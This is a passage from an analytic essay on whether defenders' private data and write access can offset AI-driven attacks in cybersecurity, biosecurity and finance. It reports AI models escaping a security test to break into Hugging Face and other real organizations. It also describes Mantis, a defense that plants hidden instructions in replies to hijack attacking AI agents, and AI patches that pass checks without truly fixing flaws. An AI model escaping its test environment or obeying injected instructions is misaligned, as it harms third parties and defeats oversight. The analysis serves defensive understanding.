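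Defenders on watch would have had a median of 15.4 hours to notice GPT-6.2 Astra, almost two-thirds less than the 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. According to techtrenches.dev, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre wrote that models released before March 2026 usually triggered obvious alerts and would probably be caught, but only in places with strong monitoring and the ability to respond. The Zero Energy results don't establish whether newer models trigger fewer obvious alerts.

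Recent break-ins on real networks are less encouraging for defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions, so it had the evidence it needed. Its AI monitoring system had connected the warning signs but failed to alert the staff on call. The company contained the intrusion on July 16, before OpenAI had linked it to the test. Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which a model had reached the internet and compromised a real organization. Two of those organizations hadn't noticed. These are only four break-ins, but in at least three the victim had the advantage Lohn describes and didn't use it in time.

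### Intruders who know the network better than its owners

The argument that privileged data favors defenders assumes that owners know their networks and attackers don't. Rob Joyce, who led the US National Security Agency's team of hackers, said in 2016 that his team took the time to know a network better than the people who designed and secured it. An intruder finds out which technologies are actually running, while the owners may know only the ones they meant to use. Lohn, who quotes Joyce, adds that this may be especially true when people mix personal and work devices.

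In 2023, staff from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) played the part of a foreign government's hackers in an exercise against a large federal agency, which had agreed to it but hadn't told its defenders. They entered through an unpatched web server, and separately by tricking an employee with an email. From that employee's computer they could read hundreds of megabytes of information about the network, because every ordinary user had access to it. They found administrators' passwords in an unprotected file, took over the agency's entire Windows network and then reached a partner organization.

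The agency's security team noticed none of this in a way that led it to investigate. After five months, CISA's staff told the team what they were doing. CISA published the results in 2024, and they show several ways in which an owner can have privileged access and get little from it:

- The agency kept many logs for only 60 to 90 days, so records of the first break-in could have disappeared before anyone thought of looking for them.
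- Security software had caught several of the hackers' tools, including the first one they sent by email, but nobody checked its alerts every day.
- A fault in one tool sent 8 gigabytes of continuous traffic through the network in an afternoon, and the monitoring software didn't treat it as unusual.
- System administrators spent weeks looking into strange activity without telling the security team. The hackers could see them doing it and simply moved their tools.

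Lohn's second argument depends on the risk that an intruder's traffic will reveal the intruder. But the 8 gigabytes went unnoticed, so an intruder on that network could have sent a great deal of data to a powerful outside model.

The hackers also read the agency's detection rules, which were visible from any machine they controlled. The rules listed folders that the monitoring software ignored, so the hackers knew where to put their files. They changed the dates on files too, which led the agency's analysts to misjudge when the break-in had happened. Attackers control part of what gets logged, so the records can mislead an AI in the same way.

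AI triage would probably have helped with the unread alerts, since a model can check every one each night. It might also have connected the administrators' findings with the security team's, if it had access to both. It couldn't have recovered logs that the agency had deleted. The defenders could establish how far the intrusion had spread only when they combined the records from individual computers, internal traffic, outgoing traffic and logins. CISA's staff had deliberately left the logs intact for them to find, which a real intruder would have no reason to do.

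## Repairing and reconfiguring systems that only the owner can change

A security team that finds signs of an intruder in its logs can lock the stolen account, install a missing update or take a server off the internet. An intruder who reads the same logs can't do any of this without first taking over an administrator's account. Write access therefore helps defenders even when attackers have the same information. For example, anyone can read Firefox's source code, but Mozilla controls what goes into the official releases.

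### From a flaw report to a protected system

If somebody tells a payroll company that its payslip page doesn't check whose payslip a user is requesting, the company's clients are safe only after five more steps.

| Step | What AI can speed up | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the flaw | Building a test copy and writing the request that opens someone else's payslip | The company's engineers, or anyone else with the code |
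| Write the patch | Finding the cause and adding the missing check | Anyone with the code can write it, but only the company can merge it (accept it into the official program) |
| Test the patch | Running existing tests and trying variations of the attack | The company, which knows how the page should behave |
| Release it | Adapting the fix to older versions that clients still use | The company |
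| Install it | Trying the update on a copy of the client's system | Whoever runs each copy of the program |

AI saves the most time on the first three steps, and an outsider can do much of that work too if the source code is public. Write access first matters when someone has to merge the patch.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

In the August 2025 final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, systems built by seven teams spent about 143 hours, without human help, searching for 63 flaws that the organizers had planted in real open-source C and Java programs. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 of the flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), at an average cost of about $152 per task. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found 37% of the flaws and patched 25%. These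 totals combine all the teams, so each system did less well by itself.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counts 18 of these flaws and 11 patches for them. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the competition's records, counts 25 flaws and 12 patches.

Many of the patches were wrong. About 84% of the winning team's patches were correct, but two other teams managed only 32% and 23%. Zhang and colleagues also gave two simpler agents, both using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an input that triggered each planted flaw. The agents produced 110 patches that passed every automatic check, but human reviewers rejected 46 of them. One kind of bad patch stopped an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds without correcting the mistake that made it endless. Another patch stopped a crash in an image program but gave the edges of pictures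 the wrong colors. The agents cost about $341 to run, while the reviewers needed two person-weeks to check the patches.

### AI-written patches in 2026

Newer models write better patches, but the same problem remains. In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested eleven agents on 213 flaws in C and C++ programs. Each agent received the code, an input that crashed the program and a report of the crash. In a preliminary study, about a quarter of agents' patches closely resembled fixes that developers had already published, so the team moved each flaw into a newer version of its program and rewrote the surrounding code. They also chose flaws whose cause was some distance from where the program crashed.

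The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the supplied crash in 97.2% of tasks. Only 81.7% of its patches held against other inputs that triggered the same flaw, and only 59.2% also left the rest of the program working correctly. Sixty-seven tasks were not solved by any agent, and allowing up to five times the budget barely helped.

One flaw that Shen and colleagues describe shows why. A program that runs Ruby code was supposed to pack long lists of inputs into a single bundle, but one part miscounted and left some lists unpacked, and another part crashed trying to open the missing bundle. The developers corrected the count. The agent instead added a check where the crash occurred, so a closely related operation still crashed, and in some cases the program now continued silently with the wrong data.

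*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) says a patch is worse than none if it blocks the known attack but breaks part of a feature, because it gives false assurance. That is slightly overstated, since such a patch may still stop a criminal who has only the known exploit. But the owner may well close the report and stop looking.

Attackers don't have this difficulty, because running an exploit shows whether it works. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) make this point in *CWE-bench*, which tests the defender's whole task. They planted new flaws in real open-source programs and gave each agent the code, an hour, and a description of the system and the threats it faced. The agents didn't know what kind of flaw to look for or how many places needed repair. A patch counted only if it blocked the team's exploits and the program still worked.

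| Model | Tasks repaired in a single attempt, of 250 | Tasks repaired in at least one of four attempts | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% | $1.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% | $3.87 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 73.6% | $0.04 |
| GLM 5.3 | 42.0% | 63.6% | $0.58 |

The figures for four attempts overstate the agents' ability, because the benchmark's own tests show which attempt worked. An owner without those tests must work out which of four plausible patches to trust.

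In one attempt, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 86% as many repair tasks as Claude Opus 5.5 did, for about a fiftieth of the price. A defender restricted to a cheap model may therefore lose fairly little repair ability, though the gap between Opus 5.5 and GLM 5.3 shows that the choice of model still matters. Different models also repaired different flaws, so the three leading agents together repaired 226 of the 250, compared with 198 for the best single agent.

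### Where Project Glasswing's fixes stall

Benchmarks don't test whether anyone will merge a good patch. The largest current source of evidence on this is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives selected defenders early access to its Mythos models. Anthropic also searches open-source software for flaws itself, reports them to maintainers, and publishes running totals. The November figures below come from Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). The May figures come from *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) and from an archived mailing-list message that quotes the dashboard at that time (Openwall, 2026).

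| Flaws in open-source software | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. By November, maintainers had patched 12% of the reported flaws, or under 2% of everything the models had flagged.

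The process stalls first at human review. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates and confirmed 94.2% as real, but this rate includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Only 1,862 of the 6,009 confirmed findings had gone to maintainers. Anthropic has sent another 3,225 reports straight to maintainers without an outside check, leaving maintainers to check them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) states that the data-transfer project curl rejected 19 of 34 such reports, confirmed six as minor and had nine left to assess.

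The second delay is with the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. Some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design patches. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports widely used JavaScript projects, stopped its security work from September 17 to October 6 to give people a rest. Gascón (2026) writes in *Newsletter #017* that unpaid volunteers do most of the security work on JavaScript software. He adds that the foundation still published a record 34 vulnerability notices in September.

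VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, counts only 217 fixes and calls the result a failure. Its count comes from Anthropic's public list of individual findings, where the number of fixes rose by just 15 in two months. The dashboard's total rose by 208 over the same period, from 421 to 629. The list reveals the details of a finding only after a waiting period, which probably explains most of the gap. Anthropic's critics have a stronger case about severity. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. Some reports may be waiting because they are not urgent.

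The open-source totals cover only flaws whose finder can't change the code. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that they omit flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. Companies that use Claude Security, a scanning tool that also proposes fixes, can merge those fixes themselves. In the tool's first three weeks, they used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws, over three times as many as maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by November. Anthropic had used its stronger Mythos models for its own search, and it attributes the difference to the companies fixing their own code. The comparison is rough because Anthropic doesn't disclose how many companies took part, how serious the flaws were or how many they left unpatched. Even so, it suggests that being able to merge a fix can matter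 more than having the best model to find the flaw.

### The race to install

Once a patch is public, attackers can compare it with the old version, as the CyberBinGym agents did, so owners have to install it before an exploit appears.

As with Firefox, a fix can become public before users can install it. Developers usually add a fix to the main branch, the current working copy of a project, and then must copy it into each older version that people still use. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, discusses research on projects that failed to copy fixes to older versions. Finding these missing fixes used to be very hard and is now very easy, and attackers can use the same method.

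Installing a patch often takes weeks. Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organizations had fully repaired only about 54% of the flaws it tracked in firewalls and similar devices at the edge of their networks, and took a median of 32 days. The first attack on LMDeploy came about half a day after the public warning, so an organization that needed 32 days to install that patch would have been exposed for more than 31 days. Halving the time would still have left it exposed for over two weeks, and only installing the patch within hours would have closed most of the gap.

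Hospitals, water companies and other operators of critical infrastructure are among the least able to move that quickly. According to Cybersecurity Dive, they typically run customized equipment on which patches are hard to test, if it can be patched at all. Tyler Nighswander of Theori, which came third in DARPA's competition, said that the company had signed agreements with fewer than five such operators to look for flaws, and that getting permission was the biggest obstacle. AI could help with testing, because teams in the competition had to build systems that check their own patches. DARPA's program manager said that much of the discussion with operators is about this feature.

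Customers might also stop waiting for vendors. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an essay by Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron, describes a possible future in which organizations use AI to write their own patches for products they have bought. The hospital would then have most of the vendor's write access, at least to its own copy. It would also be responsible for a patch that miscalculated someone's pay, and its patches might not work with the next official update. Because many AI patches fail full testing, this seems safer as a stopgap than as a routine practice.

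Attackers don't use most of the flaws that patches reveal. VulnCheck tracked 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic and found evidence of exploitation for only two. Some exploitation goes unnoticed, and attackers may exploit others later. But an organization that can't install every patch at once can avoid much of the risk by first installing the few that matter most, if it can identify them.

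The objection that patches inform attackers applies strongly to products that thousands of customers install at their own pace, but only weakly to a service that one company runs. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports that Madhavapeddy, whose website received suspicious requests minutes after a fix appeared in public, concluded that open-source projects need to patch and release faster.

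### Defenders determine the digital terrain

Owners can also protect a system without repairing the flaw. The hospital could let staff open the payslip page only from its own network until the patch arrives. Unlike a patch, this change reveals very little about the flaw to outsiders.

Lohn compares such measures to defenders digging trenches, laying mines and putting artillery on hilltops in a land battle. Computer networks are entirely artificial, so their owners can reshape them much more freely than an army can reshape terrain. An intruder who has spent weeks getting into one machine might find it unreachable when they want to use it. Defenders can also force delays, such as the lockout after too many wrong passwords, or hold large file transfers until a person approves them. These delays should work well against AI attackers, because an attacker's speed does not shorten them.

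AI could make good configuration much more common. Large companies have experts to do this work, but most other organizations don't. Lohn expects that widely available expert-level AI would let every organization protect itself about as well as the best-defended companies. Small organizations might even become harder targets, because they have fewer systems to attack. Lohn also argues that AI defenders might remove most undiscovered flaws and techniques. Attackers need a plentiful supply of these for the common view to hold that the best of them, including expert AI, can get into anything given enough time.

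The owner's power to change everything is also dangerous if misused. People can prepare stricter settings in advance and switch to them during an attack, and an AI agent could then adapt those settings as needed. But the agent might also wipe a healthy computer or shut down a service that patients need. If an attacker can trick the agent, its changes could do more harm than the intrusion. Response agents in the OpenSec tests often acted on false alarms, which suggests that owners should reserve the most drastic actions for people. Owners can also limit the damage in advance through measures such as keeping secure backups and a way to work by hand.

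### Proving that code is correct

Formal verification replaces some testing with a mathematical proof. Engineers write a specification, an exact statement of what the code must do, and a person or an AI writes a proof that the code meets it. A small program called a proof checker confirms every step and rejects faulty proofs, so the owner doesn't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof. This avoids the main weakness of AI-written patches, which can pass every test and still be wrong.

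The best-known measurement concerns compilers, the programs that turn source code into binaries. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), University of Utah researchers fed randomly generated programs to a range of compilers and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. They tested CompCert, whose core has a machine-checked proof that it translates programs correctly, for about six years of processor time and found errors only in parts the proof didn't cover.

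A proof also shows only that a system meets its specification. If the payroll company never decided whether managers may read their old team's payslips, it has no rule to prove the software follows. Anyone can try to prove properties of public code, but usually only the owner can redesign a product to make a proof feasible and then ship it. Lohn suggests that raising the share of provably secure systems would leave even superhuman attackers with fewer ways in and let defenders concentrate on the parts that remain.

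### Decoys for AI attackers

An owner can also add decoys to a network to mislead intruders, such as a fake server or a password that opens nothing. Employees have no reason to touch them, so an alert from a decoy is much more likely to be real than most alerts. An attacker has to recognize a decoy before removing it.

AI attackers may follow instructions hidden in the text they read, which defenders can exploit. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes a defense called Mantis that sets up services with deliberate weaknesses. When an AI agent attacks one, the reply contains hidden instructions that send the agent into an endless task or trick it into opening the attacker's own computer to the defender. Mantis was effective against more than 95% of the automated attacks in the paper's experiments.

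Those attacks used models from 2024, and newer models may be better at ignoring such instructions. Attackers who know about the trick can also filter the text before their model sees it. A decoy that traps an agent is closer to Swire's hidden pit than to his hidden camera, since the attacker can learn from falling in. A decoy that only raises a silent alert can keep working longer. Taking over the computer an attacker is using could also break the law, particularly if it belongs to another victim.

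## Patient records, DNA orders and payment data

Hospitals, DNA suppliers, banks and AI developers also hold records that outsiders can't read. These records can help them notice an attack sooner, if they can pick out a few suspicious entries among millions. Unlike source code, most of the records are useless for carrying out an attack. Last week's emergency-room visits, for example, wouldn't help someone start an outbreak. Keeping the records private therefore does little to stop an attack from starting.

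### Emergency-department records

Syndromic surveillance means watching patients' symptoms for unusual increases without waiting for diagnoses. In the US, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) does this through the National Syndromic Surveillance Program (NSSP). According to CDC's *About NSSP*, when a patient visits an emergency department, the hospital removes identifying details and sends the main complaint, diagnosis codes, location and some patient characteristics to a health department or a regional health data exchange. That organization passes the record to a shared platform, where public health staff can search it, often within 24 hours of the visit.

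About 85% of US emergency departments send data, and the program receives more than 10.2 million messages a day. Coverage is uneven, with at least 90% of emergency departments reporting in 38 states, according to CDC's *PHDS Progress Highlights*. Hawaii's health planning agency, SHPDA (2026), told state legislators that participation there is voluntary and leaves gaps, especially in rural areas. It supported a bill that would let the state require hospitals to report. An outbreak in a town whose hospital doesn't report would appear in the data only when patients went to a hospital that does.

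Even complete records would give an imperfect signal. A 2026 review, *Syndromic Surveillance*, describes an earlier study that compared several early indicators of an influenza epidemic. Emergency visits did best, with a sensitivity of 81% (how often the indicator detected a real epidemic) and a specificity of 75% (how often it correctly showed no epidemic). Referrals of children with flu-like symptoms had a sensitivity of 32%. At 75% specificity, weekly checks would produce about ten false alarms in 40 weeks without an epidemic.

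AI can improve the signal by reading doctors' notes. A note might mention three days of fever, a headache and no cough, while the coded record has only a code for a viral infection. Older software searches notes for keywords, but it misses colloquial phrases and handles negations such as "no cough" poorly, according to *The Performance of Large Language Models in Extracting Intestinal Symptoms*.

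In *Large Language Model Symptom Identification From Clinical Text*, McMurry, Phelan and colleagues (2025) tested four language models on emergency notes from patients with COVID-19. Experts marked which of eleven respiratory symptoms each note described. The researchers then measured how well the models and the diagnosis codes matched the experts, using an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. A method with 90% precision and 90% recall would score 90%.

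On 202 notes from Boston Children's Hospital, GPT-4 scored 91.4% and the codes scored 45.1%. On 308 notes from 21 emergency departments in Indiana, GPT-4 scored 94.0% without any adjustment, and the codes scored 26.9%.

The choice of record mattered much more than the choice of model. Llama 2, an open-weight model that was already old when the study appeared, scored 81.7% on the Boston notes. Switching from codes to notes with Llama 2 added about 37 points, and switching from Llama 2 to GPT-4 added another 10, so a hospital without the newest model could still get most of the benefit. The national program lists complaints and codes among the data it receives, but not doctors' full notes, so much of this information may never leave the hospital. A hospital could run a model on its own computers and send only the list of symptoms.

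This study tested reading rather than outbreak detection, since all the patients already had a COVID-19 diagnosis and the researchers chose notes so that each symptom, including the rare ones, appeared often enough to measure. Applying formal definitions seems harder than spotting symptoms. In *Hidden failure modes of large language models in healthcare-associated infection surveillance*, Alzyood, Veldhuis and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.1 to classify 70 invented cases by the official US definitions of hospital infections. Its initial accuracy was 78.6%, even though each case came with complete, well-organized data that real records seldom provide. Accuracy improved when the researchers changed the instructions.

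*Recent Progress in the Application of Natural Language Processing for Infectious Disease* (Martinez, Rozova and colleagues, 2026) describes other studies that found cases missing from structured records. One group searched US Department of Veterans Affairs documents for patients with COVID-19, and 36% of the cases it found had no matching laboratory data. Another group used a language model to search 187,000 messages from patients to their doctors. The model identified 3,048 messages reporting a positive test, and nearly 98% of these results appeared nowhere else in the patients' records.

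Detecting an outbreak of an unknown disease matters most for defending against deliberate attacks, and it is also the hardest case to test. One system in the review estimates how many patients with each known illness a hospital should expect on a given day. It raises an alert when the actual records are very improbable under those estimates, so it doesn't need a description of the new disease. Its estimates tracked known flu-like illnesses well, but that doesn't show that it would catch a new disease in time.

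Patient records don't contain the biological knowledge or provide the materials that someone would need to spread a disease, but the attacker would find it very hard to keep the attack out of them. People who fall ill will go to hospital and doctors will write down what they see, so the attacker can't hide the evidence as easily as an intruder in a computer network, who can change the dates on files, as the CISA team did.

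If cases in an outbreak double every three days, they grow about fivefold in a week, so officials who notice it a week earlier face about a fifth as many. But patient records contain no sign of an outbreak until people get sick, and local health departments still have to test patients and find the source.

### DNA orders

Laboratories often buy genes by sending a DNA sequence to a supplier, which makes the molecule and ships it. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues) calls this step a key choke point because it turns a digital design into physical instructions for making a protein.

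A DNA supplier sees the ordered sequence and the customer's identity and earlier orders. An outsider learns only whether the supplier accepted or refused the order. Most suppliers that screen orders compare each sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins, according to The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. This works well when the threat resembles something in the database.

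AI protein design tools could get around such comparisons because they can change a protein's sequence substantially in ways meant to preserve its function. Microsoft researchers and partners tested this in a project that began in late 2023 and is described in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025). Working only on computers, they used design tools to generate altered versions of proteins of concern and ran them through the screening software that suppliers use. Thousands passed undetected, and some screening tools did much worse than others.

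The researchers shared the problem confidentially with suppliers, biosecurity organizations and policymakers, and the developers of the screening tools wrote patches. Afterwards, the tools detected an average of 97% of the altered sequences that computer models rated as more likely to still work. This figure depends on the models' ratings being right.

A separate laboratory study suggests that the threat was less immediate than the first result implied. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, used harmless stand-ins for dangerous proteins and concluded that design tools couldn't yet reliably rewrite a protein so that it both kept working and escaped screening. Testing the redesigned proteins also took a lot of time, skill and money. These conclusions apply to the tools of 2025 and could change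 as tools improve.

As with software, it mattered who learned of the flaw first. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the team followed security researchers' practice of keeping a zero-day confidential until a patch is ready. It worked privately with its partners for ten months and delayed publication until suppliers had widely adopted the fixes.

Even then, a full list of sequences that had escaped screening would have been more useful to an attacker than to most of the journal's readers. The team asked government agencies and biosecurity groups what to publish. Some wanted full openness so that other scientists could check and extend the work, and others wanted restraint. The team published the paper but placed the sensitive data and code with a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS).

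A scientist who wants the material has to tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they plan to do with it. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. IBBIS sorts the data and code into tiers by hazard, and approved users sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms. IBBIS can also release material once the risk has passed. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the program running. The company says that, to its knowledge, no leading journal had formally endorsed such an arrangement before.

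Patient records are different, because leaking them would violate patients' privacy but wouldn't help anyone spread a disease. The screening results fail the third of the four tests, that the output should help its holder defend more than it helps an attacker. They favor defenders only as long as someone controls who reads them.

The 97% figure covers sequences checked one at a time. It doesn't measure how much a supplier gains from knowing who the customer is or what they ordered last month, which is information only suppliers have. That information should be useful, because a customer can't test a supplier's defenses in private. Each attempt costs money and leaves the supplier with a name, a delivery address and a copy of the sequence. Swire and Aitel likewise argued that attackers can't privately test programs that run on someone else's servers.

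Suppliers lose this advantage if they don't screen their orders. According to a 2026 post in the newsletter The Counterfactual, no country legally requires suppliers to screen orders or check customers. Some suppliers screen voluntarily, through bodies such as the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, but a customer they refuse can try a supplier that doesn't. In 2024 the US began asking suppliers to declare that they followed a federal screening framework, but only as a condition of federal research funding, and an executive order paused the policy in May 2025.

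Each supplier also sees only its own orders. The Scientist's article warns that AI could help someone split a dangerous design into parts that look harmless individually. Only a comparison across orders would reveal the pattern, and no single supplier could make it if the orders went to different companies.

Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill in February 2026 that addresses both problems. It would require suppliers to screen orders and customers, according to *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026), from Cotton's office. The bill's text, published by the U.S. Congress, gives the government a year after enactment to write the rules. Suppliers would also have to support a way of detecting split orders that protects customers' privacy, according to *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, a summary by the bill-tracking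 service PolicyRisk. Companies that broke the rules could face penalties of up to $750,000.

### Biological data that a rule would make private

Hospitals and suppliers collect private records in the course of their work, but scientific data about pathogens are often public, and anyone can use them to train a model. Some researchers want rules that restrict access to the most dangerous pathogen data, making them a kind of privileged data.

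More than 100 researchers endorsed controls of this kind at a conference marking 50 years since the 1975 Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Crook and Pannu, 2026) proposes basing such controls on five Biosecurity Data Levels for pathogen data. The more a type of data would contribute to dangerous capabilities in a model trained on it, the higher its level, and each level has its own technical restrictions. The paper also sets out how to govern dangerous data that scientists create in the future.

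This secrecy, unlike that of patient records, would hinder an attacker directly, but data already on the internet would stay available. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) notes that even if a developer leaves such data out of a model's training, someone else can train the model further on whatever is still online. The controls would therefore work best for unpublished data.

Pannu told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access to such data, but that nobody should post it where no one can track who downloads it. Without expert guidance on which data is risky, some developers now make their best guess and voluntarily leave out viral data.

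Restricting data can also hinder defenders. Scientists need pathogen data most urgently during an outbreak, when they are designing tests and vaccines, and slow approval could delay them. The scheme would need a fast exception for emergencies.

A model trained on restricted data keeps some of what it learned, so anyone who can use the model gets part of the benefit without seeing the data. This complication doesn't arise with hospital or bank records. If an approved laboratory trained such a model and released it to the public, it would undo much of the restriction. Controlling the data therefore does little without also controlling the models trained on them.

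### Payments that cross several banks

Criminals who launder money often move it through many accounts at different banks. Each bank sees only the payments to and from its own customers, so a chain of transfers that looks odd as a whole may look ordinary to each bank involved. The operator of a payment system can see the whole chain but knows much less than the banks do about the people behind the accounts.

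The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, has tested how much a wider view of payments helps detect money laundering. BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* (2023) used artificial payments with laundering schemes hidden among them. BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora Phase 2* reports that the data covered six countries, 29 financial institutions and more than 155,000 accounts.

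Banks mostly look for suspicious payments with fixed rules, such as a limit on transfer size. In one experiment, a rule-based system with access to one bank's data at a time found at most 25% of the launderers. Machine-learning models found more than twice as many. The best was a graph neural network, which learns from the pattern of who pays whom. It found about 80% when it had access to payments across all the countries in the experiment.

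Real banks could not simply hand over their customers' payments, partly because of privacy law, so the team also tried several ways of pooling data while hiding personal details:

| Arrangement | Share of launderers found |
|---|---|
| One bank at a time, fixed rules | up to 25% |
| Disguised data pooled within each country | about 60% |
| Disguised data pooled within each country, with the countries training a shared model | about 70% |
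| Disguised data pooled across all countries | about 75% |

In the third arrangement, countries share what their models have learned but not the payments themselves, a method called federated learning. The team also tried this method between banks, with every payment staying at its own bank. This found slightly fewer launderers than the 70% in the table and cut false alarms by only 40% compared with the fixed rules, while pooling across countries cut them by up to 80%. The strongest protection, keeping all the data encrypted even during calculations, was unworkable because the encrypted files were too large.

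BIS describes the result as finding up to three times as much money laundering. That overstates the value of the data, because the comparison replaces fixed rules with machine learning as well as one bank's data with every bank's.

Most of the machine-learning models trained on labeled examples produced about 40% fewer false alarms than the rules when using data from one bank at a time, and about 75% fewer when using data from a whole country. For every 100 false alarms from the rules, that leaves about 60 with single-bank data and about 25 with national data, so the wider data alone removed more than half of those 60.

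Project Hertha, which the BIS ran with the Bank of England, made a cleaner comparison. BIS Innovation Hub's *Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time retail payment systems* describes 308 million artificial payments between 1.8 million accounts at eight imaginary banks, including 2,000 laundering schemes. The team applied the same type of model to the banks' data and to the payment system's data, which included only the time, amount and purpose of each payment and coded identifiers for the two accounts. In every case the model flagged the riskiest 1% of accounts.

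| Who looks for illicit accounts | All schemes | Types of scheme seen in training | New types of scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each bank alone | 44% | 52% | 33% |
| Payment system alone | 39% | 48% | 31% |
| Banks that also use the payment system's risk scores | 49% | 57% | 41% |

In the training data, 1% of accounts were illicit. At that rate, a million accounts would include 10,000 illicit ones, and the model would flag 10,000 accounts. A bank working alone would catch 4,400 of the illicit accounts and wrongly flag 5,600 customers. With the payment system's scores, it would catch 4,900 and wrongly flag 5,100.

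This gain, about 12% more illicit accounts found, is much smaller than Aurora's, and BIS calls it material but small. The wider view doubled detection accuracy for some schemes that spread money over many accounts at several banks, but it helped little with schemes that used few accounts or mixed in cash. The gain was also larger for new types of scheme, at about a quarter more accounts, and criminals have good reason to invent such schemes.

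Records of past cases helped more than the wider view did. The payment system's model, which had learned from accounts already known to be illicit, found 39% of illicit accounts. A method that looked only for unusual behavior, without any past cases, found 6%. Outsiders don't have these confirmed cases, and neither does the payment system unless banks report what their investigations found. Hertha's design depends on such reports, and banks would have to keep sending them as criminals changed their methods.

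Replacing the payment system's standard model with a newer deep-learning one also raised its average precision, a score that combines accuracy over different numbers of flagged accounts, from 0.40 to 0.46. Adding the payment system's scores to the banks' own monitoring raised the banks' average precision from 0.44 to 0.50. In this payment case, the wider data and the better model improved detection by about the same amount.

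Both projects used artificial data. Hertha's criminal schemes were based on published reports and expert advice, so the results show how well AI finds schemes that experts can already describe. The data also left out business accounts. In a trial reported by Swift (2025), the network that carries payment messages between banks, 13 banks trained a shared model that was twice as good at finding known frauds as a model trained on one bank's data. That trial also used artificial transactions, but Swift planned to use real ones in the next round.

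Evidence from real payments is more limited. Pay.UK, which runs Britain's main systems for transfers between bank accounts, gave three companies records of past payments from a group of banks. Its announcement, *Pay.UK's Fraud Detection Pilot Exceeds Expectations, Detecting Over £112m Worth of Fraud*, reports that their models detected 40% more fraud on average, with five false alarms for each real case. Visa, one of the three, says its model identified 54% of the fraudulent payments that the banks' own systems had missed.

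These figures come from companies that sell such services, and from past payments, where criminals had no chance to react. As in Aurora, the tests used new models as well as wider data. Still, the pilot supports the idea that payments from many banks contain signs of fraud that single banks miss. Australia's financial intelligence agency, AUSTRAC, has collected real records of cash deposits from the country's four largest banks, according to its *Harnessing data for a clearer picture of money laundering*, which gives no figure for how much more laundering this revealed.

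A thief doesn't need any of these records to steal. The risk scores would show a launderer which accounts to abandon, and a blocked payment reveals some of this too. The operator of the payment system can't question the customer or close the account, so in Hertha's design it passes its scores to the banks, which decide what to do. As with the vendor and the hospital that buys its payroll software, one organization sees the problem and another can fix it.

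### The usage logs of AI providers

A company that runs an AI model for its customers can record each account's requests and the model's answers. Suppose forty accounts opened in the same week each ask for help with a different part of a program that steals passwords. Any one request might look like homework, but the company can see that the parts fit together. Each victim sees only the finished program, and probably only after it has run.

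The criminals don't need the logs to commit the crime. They would like to know which requests cause the provider to close an account, and they learn a little from each closed account. They can also divide the work between providers, as launderers divide payments between banks, so each provider sees only part of it.

Anthropic searched logs of its own test runs and found break-ins that two of the victims had missed, which gives some idea of what such records can reveal. These test logs were probably easier to search than customer logs would be. A company can also have logs and not use them in time, as happened when OpenAI was late to discover its models' role in the Hugging Face break-in.

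Developers of open-weight models don't get such logs, because users can run the models on their own computers without sending requests to the developer's servers. Lee built the Firefox exploits with one of these models, GLM 5.3. If a criminal did the same on a private machine, the developer would have no record of it and no account to close. A company that rents out computers with an open-weight model installed can keep logs, but a user who wants to avoid them can move to a private machine.

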